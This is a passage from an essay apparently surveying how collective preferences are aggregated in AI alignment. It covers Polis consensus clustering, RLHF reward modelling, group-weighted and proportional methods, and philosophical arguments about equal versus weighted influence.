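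They also report a bug, which they planned to fix, that counted removed statements as though everyone had voted on them. In a conversation with 1,127 statements, 852 of them removed, the same person's factor would be only about 1.1. The bug would matter more when moderators remove a larger share of statements, and here they removed about three quarters. The paper on the 2023 experiment doesn't say whether the bug affected the groups.

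#### Votes that move a person between groups

A vote affects the approval rate for its own statement, and it can also change which group the voter belongs to. When 90% of the 800 and 30% of the 200 approve, suppose one of the 720 approvers in the large group changes her answers to other statements and moves to the small group as a result. The rates become 719/799 and 61/201, and GAC rises from 0.270 to 0.273. This changes the score about eight times as much as changing her vote on the statement itself would.

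Someone who knew where the groups lay could exploit this by answering like a member of the small group on statements she doesn't care about, to gain influence over the ones she does. Polis can show participants the map while they vote, though organisers can turn it off. There is no sign that anyone tried this strategy in 2023, and it would have been hard to do well with votes spread over so many statements. A person can also change groups without doing anything, because other people's votes move the centres and determine the averages in her empty cells.

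The paper on the 2023 experiment recommends testing how sensitive such results are to the choices made in producing them. For the clustering, a developer could repeat the calculation with two to five groups and different ways of filling empty cells, then see which statements stay above the cutoff. The selection of a statement that passes under only one version would depend on the software's settings as much as on the public's views. The anonymised votes and code are public, so outsiders could run this test on the 2023 data.

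### Is it consensus?

Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, makes a more basic criticism in *Computing consensus*. She argues that Polis's developers have turned consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. In her view, the result is an illusion of consensus, detached from the conflicts and relationships in which people form opinions.

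Connor describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no connection between the statements people had supposedly agreed on. The software had grouped people by how they voted, regardless of what the statements meant. Connor found no other public complaint like his, but she draws mainly on the developers' public remarks and on media coverage. Her article is therefore better evidence of how the developers think about democracy than of how often users are dissatisfied with Polis.

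The complaint about unconnected statements also applies to an AI constitution, even though training can apply principles one at a time, because people who approve each principle separately haven't agreed on what to do when two conflict. For example, the public constitution requires the model both to go along with questions "without filter" and to refuse help with unlawful acts. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that it left such trade-offs to the model, and suggests that participants could deliberate with one another in future.

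Connor doesn't discuss how much influence each person has, but her account of the groups is relevant to that. When countries have equal votes, a resident of a small country knows why her vote counts for more, and her government can defend the arrangement. A member of an opinion group, however, may never learn that the group exists. The group has no representative and is defined only by the votes, so its members never asked for their veto and can't decide together how to use it.

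### Community Models

The Collective Intelligence Project later turned the method into a tool that any community can use with its own model. The project's *Community Models* describes how members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and how GAC selects the ones with high support in every group. The resulting constitution guides the model without retraining it. The model compares each request with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

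The three communities were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and a project for people returning to society after long prison terms. The last group's constitution included a rule that the model should recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, a need outside experts would probably have missed. All three finished their constitutions, but their members didn't use the resulting chatbots much. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people can already adjust a personal chatbot by telling it what they want, and that collective rules are more useful for systems individuals can't control, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutors.

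In a small community, GAC can let far fewer than 49% of people block a statement, although the project presents it as an alternative to a rule under which 51% can overrule 49%. Suppose 40 people form groups of 30 and 10, everyone votes, and the community uses the threshold from 2023. If three of the ten pass or disagree, their group's smoothed approval rate is 8/12, or 67%, and the statement fails even if the other 37 people all approve. Small and colleagues warn that Polis needs at least dozens of participants to work well. With only 40, a few different votes could lead the clustering to put those three in the larger group, and the same 37 approvals would then be enough for the statement to pass.

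## Training a model on many people's ratings

In Polis, a developer can look up how many members of each group approved a principle. In standard RLHF, the aggregation is harder to see because it happens while the developer fits a reward model. The developer pools every rater's comparisons, ignores who made them, and fits a single score to each answer.

The usual reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If the model gives A a probability of q, a choice of A pushes d up by 1 − q and a choice of B pushes it down by q. These pushes balance when q equals p, the share of comparisons that favour A. At that point, d is ln(p/(1 − p)).

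Changing one comparison changes p by the same amount, no matter who made it. So people who judge the same pairs equally often have equal influence, though people who answer more prompts have more. No single comparison can have an influence greater than 1, however strongly the rater feels.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose B with probability 0.99. If everyone makes one comparison, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 54.4% of them. A's fitted score is therefore 0.18 higher than B's, and training moves the model towards A.

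A developer who knew each person's choice probabilities could instead apply the formula to each person separately and average the results. On the model's scale, the utility of A minus the utility of B is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for someone in the majority. For someone in the minority, it is ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60. The average is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60 = −0.52, so B scores higher than A.

The two methods disagree because only pooling limits the influence of a strong preference. If the minority chose B with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.99, their utility gap would double to 9.21 and the average utility gap would fall to −2.37, but A's share of the pooled comparisons would fall only from 54.4% to 54.0%.

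Pooling comes closer to equal influence, because each person contributes at most one choice per comparison. Averaging utilities gives more influence to people with larger gaps between their utilities, just as averaging ratings without rescaling does. It also treats consistent choices as strong preferences, though a rater who picks B 99 times in 100 may just be reading carefully.

A developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons alone which situation they are in. If every person chose A with probability 0.544, the pooled comparisons would look the same, but the average utility gap would be 0.18 in A's favour. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choice rates therefore can't reliably identify the answer with the higher average utility, even when there are only two answers.

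They also describe research in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about their structure. Suppose each person judged A against B twice, independently. In the divided population, 88% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the uniform one. Each of OpenAI's participants ranked answers to at least five prompts, so this kind of information can exist, but a developer discards it by ignoring which person made each comparison.

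### More than two answers

With several answers to choose from, pooling behaves like a Borda count, in that the fitted scores rank each answer by how often people prefer it to one drawn at random from the candidates. This result assumes that the developer knows how often people prefer each answer to every other answer, and that the model can give each answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF in 2023.

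At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score improves the fit, so the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although a majority ranks A first. If C had not been included, A would have won.

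C might be just a badly worded version of B. A language model often writes the candidate answers, so the number of near-copies it happens to produce can overturn a majority even if nobody changes their vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but the developer still has to decide what counts as close.

A real reward model also can't score every answer separately, because it has to generalise to answers nobody has rated. It learns from features that answers share, so one person's comparison on one prompt affects scores on others. Halpern and colleagues report that the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, because other comparisons have a stronger effect on how it scores the shared features.

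Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how far RLHF can fall short of the best average welfare. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−ηg), where g is her utility for A minus her utility for B, and η is how consistently people choose. When η is 5, someone with the largest possible gap, 1, picks the option she prefers 99.3% of the time.

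According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large, RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model can deliver as little as about 1/η of the best achievable average utility. Gölz and co-authors prove that this share never falls below the order of 1/η². If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a share above about 2/η. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats by majority, reaches that limit.

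The worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent, because someone with a slight preference then gives almost the same answers as someone with a strong one. Shirali and co-authors (2025) also connect the shortfall to disagreement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that pooled training is off by a variance term that depends on how dispersed preferences are. In the two-answer case, pooling and averaging utilities agree exactly when everyone has the same gap.

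### From scores to answers

The outcome for a minority also depends on how strictly the developer penalises drift from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give a formula in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(strength × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. A weaker penalty means a higher strength.

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and 54.4% of comparisons favour A. At a strength of 1, the trained model gives A 54.4% of the time. This rises to 85% at a strength of 10 and 97% at a strength of 20. Without any penalty, the model always gives A. The raters all have the same influence at every strength, but the 45.6% of choices that went to B affect the model's answers less as the strength rises, and not at all without the penalty.

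Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This is a form of two-step aggregation in which the people who judged the same pair form a group. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, the share of labels favouring A rises from 54.4% to 56.6%. With 101 raters it rises to about 81%. Most of the disagreement is removed before the reward model is trained, so a low training strength can no longer preserve it.

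### A reward model for each group

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit a reward model for each group and then combine the scores. Suppose groups of 900 and 100 people rate two answers, A and B, from 0 to 10, and each model outputs its group's average rating. The larger group's averages are 8 for A and 6 for B, and the smaller group's are 4 for A and 5 for B.

| Way of combining | Score of A | Score of B | Effect of one point from one of the 900 | Effect of one point from one of the 100 |
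|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted sum | 7.6 | 5.9 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Equal-weight sum | 6 | 5.5 | 1/1,800 | 1/200 |
| Max-min rule | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1/100 |

The max-min rule chooses the option that is best for the group that fares worst. Chakraborty and co-authors built it into a training method called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as maximising the minimum satisfaction across groups. Here the rule chooses B, and the 900 have no influence unless they lower a rating so far that they become the worst-off group. The size of the worst-off group doesn't matter, so if it had five members, each could move the score by a fifth of a point by changing a rating by one point.

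This makes the rule sensitive to chance when groups are small. If 19 countries with 37 raters each all have a true approval rate of 70%, the lowest observed rate will average about 56%. The developer would be training the model for whichever country's sample happened to be the most critical.

Weighting groups by size equalises individual influence when groups report averages, as the table assumes, but not when they report Bradley-Terry scores. When n people each compare A with B once and a share p choose A, one changed choice moves p by 1/n and the fitted gap between the two scores by about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). Multiplying by the size weight n/N, where N is the total number of people, leaves 1/(N × p × (1 − p)), so a person has more influence the closer their group is to unanimity.

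Suppose the 60% majority and the 40% minority are groups of 600 and 400 people with separate reward models. The sum of their gaps, weighted by group size, is −0.52, which is again the average utility. Changing one choice moves this sum by about 0.011 in the group of 600 and 0.10 in the group of 400, nine times as much. With equal weights, the ratio is about 14. A unanimous group would have an infinite gap and would outweigh everyone else unless the developer capped its scores. The developer can restore equal influence by instead averaging the groups' predicted probabilities, weighted by size. This gives 54.4% for A, as in the single pool.

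Max-min also has a problem with Bradley-Terry scores, because they have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the choices the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but it can stop the group from ever counting as the worst off. Suppose the trained model may mix answers A and B. If the developer shifts each group's scores to average zero, the best mix for the worse-off group is half A and half B. If the developer instead sets each group's less preferred answer to zero, the best mix is 68% A.

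Size weights also require every person to belong to exactly one group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against applying them to overlapping groups. If a developer fits one model for women and another for people over 60, a 65-year-old woman is counted in both groups, while a 30-year-old man isn't counted at all.

### Combining countries without sharing their data

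In federated RLHF, raters' data stay with their group and only the group's scores reach the developer, who has to combine preferences in two steps. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares ways of doing this. It uses 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of global attitudes and treats each country as a group.

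For each country, a small model predicted how its people would divide among the options. A central language model with about two billion parameters then estimated what a typical group would prefer. Each country's score measured how well this estimate matched the small model's prediction for that country, and the central model learned from the combined score.

Srewa and colleagues tested four ways to combine the countries' scores: the plain average, the minimum (the max-min rule), the maximum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries that have scored badly so far. None of these takes population into account. Under the plain average, someone in a country of 10 million people has 100 times the weight of someone in a country of a billion, if each country's survey represents its population.

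The adaptive rule bases the weights on past scores. When there are many countries, one whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much influence. But the rule reverts to the plain average when the countries' scores are similar enough, which Srewa and colleagues define as a fairness index of at least 0.9.

The combining rule made little difference when the task was to estimate the share of people choosing each option. On one measure of distance, where 0 is a perfect match, the average, minimum and adaptive rules all reached a mean of 0.05, and 0.06 for the worst-off country. The adaptive rule's result is unsurprising because the model already scored 0.98 on the fairness index for that measure before this training, so the rule would have worked mostly like the plain average.

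The rules differed more when the model had to rank the options. The table shows results for models trained and tested on a score that credits each correctly placed option, with more credit for the top places. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Combining rule | Average over countries | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum (max-min) | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
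| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The max-min rule did worst for the worst-off country, which it was meant to protect. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did best for the worst-off country, with a score of 0.61, but their results table gives that figure as the average over countries. The plain-average rule did best for the worst-off country. The differences are small and reported without error margins, so they are weak evidence for any ranking of the rules. They show that a rule can prioritize the worst-off group during training and still fail to help it, perhaps because taking the minimum discards what the model could have learned from every other country.

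Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions may be fairly easy for countries to agree on. A harder test would use questions on which countries want opposite things, where the choice of weights would have more effect.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

All of these methods need to know which group a rater belongs to. Kim and colleagues estimate the mix of opinions from pooled comparisons, without group labels. They define a group as the people who rank the same answer first, and aim for a model that gives each answer roughly in proportion to the size of its group. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, the model should give A about 51% of the time, whereas RLHF and NLHF without a drift penalty would always give A.

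The estimate relies on an upper bound on the share of people who rank an answer first. Everyone who ranks answer A first also prefers A to each other answer, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the lowest share who prefer A in any of these pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues calculate this bound for every answer and make the model's probabilities proportional to the bounds.

Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A.

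| Answer | True share of first choices | Upper bound | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 37.5% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 45.8% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 16.7% |

The bounds add up to 1.2, so every answer gets at least 83% (1/1.2) of its true share. People who rank B first get 131% of their true share, about 1.6 times as much per person as the others. RLHF without a drift penalty would always give B, because B has the highest average win rate against its rivals (67.5%, compared with 45% for A and 37.5% for C).

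Perfect proportionality is impossible with pooled comparisons because populations with different favourites can produce the same results. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Any two of the answers could therefore share all the first choices. A model must give at least one of the three no more than a third of the time, and that answer might be the favourite of half the population, so no method can guarantee an answer more than two thirds of its true share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method can guarantee more than 2/M of that share.

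A developer can avoid the problem by asking people for their first choice. OpenAI's participants ranked all four answers to each prompt, so OpenAI could have counted how many people ranked each answer first.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the model give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it.
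- Population-proportional alignment: every answer gets at least some minimum fraction of its share of first choices.
- Population-bounded manipulability: the frequency that a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting has a ceiling that depends on the group's size.

RLHF and NLHF violate the last two. Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but a developer can't implement it from pooled comparisons alone. The limit on manipulation is fairly loose. In the worst case, a group with a 20% share could raise its favourite to 60%, while under random dictatorship it would stay at 20%.

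Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because no method can both give every answer a fixed fraction of its share and always choose an answer that beats all the others head to head. Kim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable setting that moves the model gradually from proportional answers towards the answer with the highest bound.

Tests of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and a language model with three billion parameters. The table compares the fully proportional setting with a standard method, which for the language model was direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is how often people prefer a method's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. The last column gives the lowest fraction of its share that any answer received.

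| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |

The film results show how much popularity a developer may have to give up for proportionality. They also show that a group gains less by misreporting its preferences under the new method. Misreporting gained a group's favourite film an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under a setting of the new method that leaned slightly towards the majority.

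The evidence for language models is more limited. The colour preferences came from 1,000 simulated raters. Another language model, GPT-4.1, made the comparisons about expertise and style and classified the trained model's answers. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

Their standard also ignores second and lower choices, so it can give a divisive answer more often than a compromise that nearly everyone likes. And matching overall shares doesn't ensure that each group gets answers that fit its own preferences. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size prefer A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences serves both badly, but it still matches the population exactly because it gives A half the time overall.

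### A lottery inside one model

A random dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of being the person whose preferences decide the outcome. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can reproduce its expected effect on everyone's welfare, so a chatbot developer does not need a separate model for each person to achieve that effect.

The proof assumes linear utilities, meaning each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as in the Moral Machine study by Noothigattu and colleagues. The model has its own weights, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that it chooses one answer over another.

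Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model by its impact. For each question, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first answer, then multiply the result by the first answer's features minus the second's. The impact is the average of these products over all the questions the model will face. Multiplying it by a person's weights, feature by feature, and adding up the results gives her welfare relative to a model that flips a coin. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every person, even if they answer individual questions differently.

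The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of the impacts that the individuals would choose. The achievable impacts form a convex set, which means that any average of points in the set is also in the set. A single model can achieve any impact in the interior of the set and can come arbitrarily close to any impact on the edge.

Suppose 60% of people want more cautious answers and 40% want less cautious ones. A chatbot faces two questions equally often. The two possible answers to the first question differ by one point of caution, and those to the second differ by three. A random dictatorship chooses the more cautious answer to each question 60% of the time. A single model that weights caution at about 0.163 chooses the more cautious answer 54% of the time for the first question and 62% for the second. Average caution is the same under both methods, so everyone's expected welfare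 is too.

The single model also spreads the minority's wins over many questions. If one person were drawn to make every decision, the minority would win either every dispute or none.

A lottery with equal chances is a form of equal influence because each of N people has a 1/N chance of deciding, whatever the others want. For 1,000 people, that is a decisiveness of 0.001, compared with 0.025 in a direct majority vote under the coin-flip model, but the lottery's figure doesn't depend on any assumption about how people vote. A developer could also draw a group first and then one of its members, and each person's chance would stay equal if each group's chance of being drawn were proportional to its size.

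Nobody gains by lying in such a lottery, because a person's report matters only if she is drawn. When comparisons are pooled, however, raters with noisy choices can gain by pretending to be certain. If the 60% of raters who choose A with probability 0.9 chose it every time, A's share of the pool would rise from 54.4% to 60.4%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF has the same expected effect as picking a rater at random for each question and copying her choice, provided the training questions resemble those the model will face. This is a random dictatorship when raters choose without noise and the same pool of raters covers every question. The result applies to a model that chooses answers with the probabilities its scores predict, which corresponds to a training strength of 1. A model trained without a drift penalty would instead always choose the highest-scoring answer.

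People's chances in this hidden lottery depend on who rates and how often. The revised version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that a developer therefore sets these chances implicitly when it assembles the pool of raters. In a random dictatorship, the developer has to choose them openly and in advance.

Giving everyone an equal chance of deciding the outcome can greatly reduce welfare, because the draw doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the case where average utility favours B by 0.52, always choosing B yields 0.26 more average utility than a coin flip. A random dictatorship chooses A 60% of the time, which yields 0.05 less than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the proportional loss has no upper limit in the worst case, in which a few people feel very strongly and nearly everyone else leans slightly the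 other way.

Nothing this extreme appeared in four real datasets, which recorded people's choices about donated kidneys, donated food, the Moral Machine's accidents and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people who had each made at least 20 comparisons. According to the revised version, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable average welfare in all four datasets. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger, since it makes no difference who decides when everyone prefers the same answer. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered.

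When raters chose almost without noise, welfare also varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under RLHF or a model that maximised average welfare. Under all three methods, some people in the chatbot data were still worse off than with a coin flip. These findings depend on how well linear utilities describe people. For the chatbot data, the researchers reduced each answer to 15 features, and they acknowledge that omitted features could make the guarantees only approximate.

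As an alternative, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. This method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, so it gives up equal influence to prevent harm. In the chatbot data, raising the floor reduced average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for the reduction. When the floor is as high as possible, the method becomes a max-min rule for individuals, and the least satisfied raters largely determine how the model behaves for everyone.

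## Arguments for and against equal influence

Whether a developer should give up some equality of influence to prevent harm depends on why equal influence matters. Its defenders usually argue that people have equal moral standing, that nobody should have an arbitrary advantage, and that people who are outvoted have a reason to accept the result if every vote counted equally.

### From equal standing to equal votes

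*Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* proposes giving each person's opinion equal weight in public decisions. It cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's judgment that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". If Dahl is right, a developer can't discount someone's answers because that person is poor or has unusual opinions. But equal worth doesn't by itself require equal votes, just as a doctor can regard her patients as equals and still spend most of the day with the sickest.

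A ban on arbitrary advantage comes close to requiring equal influence. Iason Gabriel argues that because people disagree deeply about morality, a developer can't expect everyone to accept its own moral theory. He concludes that the principles for an AI should come from a process that people can regard as fair. This makes equal influence the default, because anyone who wants more than an equal share has to give the others a reason. Having more at stake might be such a reason.

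Giving people unequal votes can also be objectionable because it ranks them, even if it never changes a result. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends democracy largely on this ground, arguing that people can live together as equals only if they have equal opportunities to influence the decisions that govern them. This argument is strong for citizens of a state but weaker for 1,000 strangers who answer a survey once and never learn how much each other's answers count. It would become stronger if chatbots came to govern more of people's lives.

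Guerrero's *Power Inversion Democracy* describes people who want to work together but disagree about what to do. They could go their separate ways, or act only when everyone agrees, which might mean never acting. The obvious alternative is to give everyone an equal vote. Someone who loses by 600 votes to 400 then knows that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If the 400 had won because their votes counted double, the 600 would want a justification for the difference.

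An equal vote does little for people who always lose, such as a minority of 100 facing a united group of 900. The political theorist Charles Beitz asks whether each citizen could reasonably accept the terms on which everyone takes part, and he doesn't think fair terms always require equal power. Equal influence is therefore best treated as a presumption, which is strongest when people have similar amounts at stake and different people lose on different issues.

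### Influence, interests and satisfaction

Treating people equally in a procedure may mean giving them equal influence on it, giving their interests equal consideration, or leaving them equally satisfied. Suppose a developer has to choose one format for a chatbot's answers. Of 1,000 users, 50 rely on screen readers, which read text aloud but can't interpret the chatbot's diagrams. The table shows how well each format would serve each user, from 0 to 100.

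| Format | Each of the 950 | Each of the 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 80 | 10 | 76,500 |
| Plain text | 78 | 60 | 77,100 |
| One-sentence answers | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |

If each user casts one vote for the format that serves them best, diagrams win 950 to 50. If the developer weighs every point of benefit equally, regardless of who receives it, plain text wins. One-sentence answers are the only format that leaves everyone equally satisfied, but they are worse than plain text for all 1,000 users.

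Few people would defend strictly equal satisfaction after seeing the last row. The harder choice is between equal influence and equal consideration of interests. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that when people have interests in matters they can only settle together, equal consideration of those interests requires equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when people have unequal stakes, equal power lets small interests override large ones. The 50 users' interests are overridden in this way when diagrams win.

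### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are right for a general election, where citizens have roughly similar stakes, but wrong for many narrower decisions.

A formal argument against equal influence uses a theorem about weighted majority voting. For each pair of options, each person gets as many votes as the difference the choice makes to her. Suppose 1,000 people choose between diagrams and plain text. The 50 screen-reader users get 50 votes each and favor plain text, while the other 950 people get two votes each and favor diagrams. Plain text wins by 2,500 to 1,900, and the margin of 600 equals the difference between the two options' total benefits. The option with the higher total always wins, so the results can't form a cycle in which A beats B,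 B beats C, and C beats A.

The developer has to recalculate the weights for each pair of options. Between diagrams and one-sentence answers, a screen-reader user has 40 points at stake and anyone else has 30, so her vote counts a third more than anyone else's, rather than 25 times as much. The theorem also covers rules that give priority to people who are badly off. Under one such rule, the developer takes the square root of every number in the table before calculating the weights, and a screen-reader user then counts about 41 times as much as anyone else in the choice between diagrams and plain text.

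Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning suggests that a developer who knew everyone's stakes would still need a vote, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to someone but not which side she is on. For example, a developer can often guess that formatting matters more to people who use screen readers without knowing which format they prefer.

Deciding who should measure the stakes is much harder. If people report their own and may claim up to 50 votes, everyone has a reason to claim 50, which makes the votes equal again. If the developer estimates the stakes, it can use its estimates to decide the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to assess people's interests using a conception of social justice, rather than count strong feelings as stakes, but people who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion probably also disagree about what harms a believer. Even philosophers who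 favour unequal votes disagree about the right weights. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and they defend another.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's best reply is that influence only needs to be roughly proportional to people's stakes, and that such arrangements are already common. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and every election gives no weight to people outside the electorate. When only one person has a stake in a decision, that person should decide alone. A developer could apply this by making the format a personal setting, so nobody has to vote on it or measure anyone's stake.

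User settings don't help when one user's choice affects other people. For example, when a survey asks how far a chatbot should help someone write about a named private individual, the person with the most at stake may never use the chatbot. A survey that gives all users equal influence would then leave her out, while the proportionality principle would include her. This seems to be a better reason for changing who takes part than for giving participants finely graded weights.

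### Extra weight for minorities and countries

The usual argument for giving members of a persistent minority more influence is that they can lose every vote when all votes count equally. GAC gives more influence to members of small opinion groups, and the max-min rule chooses the outcome that is best for the worst-off group. But everyone belongs to many minorities, so someone has to decide which ones should get more influence.

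Suppose that, of 1,000 participants, 200 belong to a religious minority, 200 belong to a linguistic minority and 200 live in rural areas. If these traits are independent, eight people have all three. The developer divides participants into groups and averages the groups' preferences, giving each group equal weight.

| Traits used to form groups | Number of groups | Influence of someone with all three traits | Influence of someone in the religious minority only |
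|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Religion and language | 4 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| Religion, language and residence | 8 | 15.6 | 0.98 |

An influence of 1 is an equal share. In the last row, each of the eight people with all three traits has 64 times the influence of each of the 512 with none, while someone who belongs only to the religious minority no longer has any advantage. Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing people into finer groups also leaves fewer respondents in each group, so the estimates become less certain as the weights grow.

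A developer could give extra weight only to groups with a history of exclusion, which is less arbitrary than weighting every small group, but it would still have to judge which histories qualify. It could instead limit what the majority can decide, without changing the weight of anyone's vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see basic rights as limits of this kind, since rights protect matters in which other people have little or no stake. A rule that a chatbot must never insult users for their religion would protect members of any faith, including faiths with too few members to form a group in the survey.

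Equal weight for countries raises the same problem on a larger scale. With the population figures used for the EU, averaging German and Maltese opinion equally would give a Maltese about 206 times the influence of a German. Kurz and colleagues interpret "one person, one vote" as requiring equal influence across groups of different sizes, and no one could call this equal in that sense. (Square-root weights are a different matter, because for independent bloc votes they are meant to equalise individuals.)

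Defenders of equal weights for countries or cultures can reply that a way of life deserves protection however few people share it, and that a global average could leave small countries with a chatbot designed for large ones. This concern is serious, but separate chatbots would address it more directly than giving each country an equal vote. Conitzer and colleagues discuss building several systems, grouping people either in advance by country or afterwards by their answers. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

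### Extra weight for experts

There is a good argument for unequal votes when a question has a correct answer. Suppose people judge independently whether a chatbot's claim about a drug is true, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for an expert who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for a layperson who is right 60% of the time. Five laypeople who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6 and six by about 11.4, so the expert should outweigh five of them but not six.

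The calculation requires knowing how often each person is right. A developer can check people's answers about drugs against established facts, but no such facts settle how permissive a chatbot should be about political satire. The developer would have to pick experts by their reputation or the quality of their judgment, and it would probably see good judgment in people who agree with it, which would make the selection circular.

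Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for expertise when people's interests differ. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes, partly because he thought they were better at judging impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, or any special inclination to advance them. Experts can legitimately have more influence by persuading others with good reasons, which affects the decision through the votes of the people they persuade.

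This suggests letting experts brief participants before an equal vote, as citizens' assemblies do. The problem of selection remains because someone still chooses the speakers, but participants can reject what they hear.

### A food charity's unequal votes

People sometimes choose unequal weights for themselves. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. The staff allocated donations by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. An algorithm could spread the food more fairly, but it might make the drives longer.

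Participants trained models to represent them. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible donation recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other features, and some also wrote their own scoring rules. For every donation, each participant's model ranked the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

All but one of the participants Lee and colleagues asked thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. The researchers averaged the weights participants proposed for each group and divided each group's votes evenly among its members.

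| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

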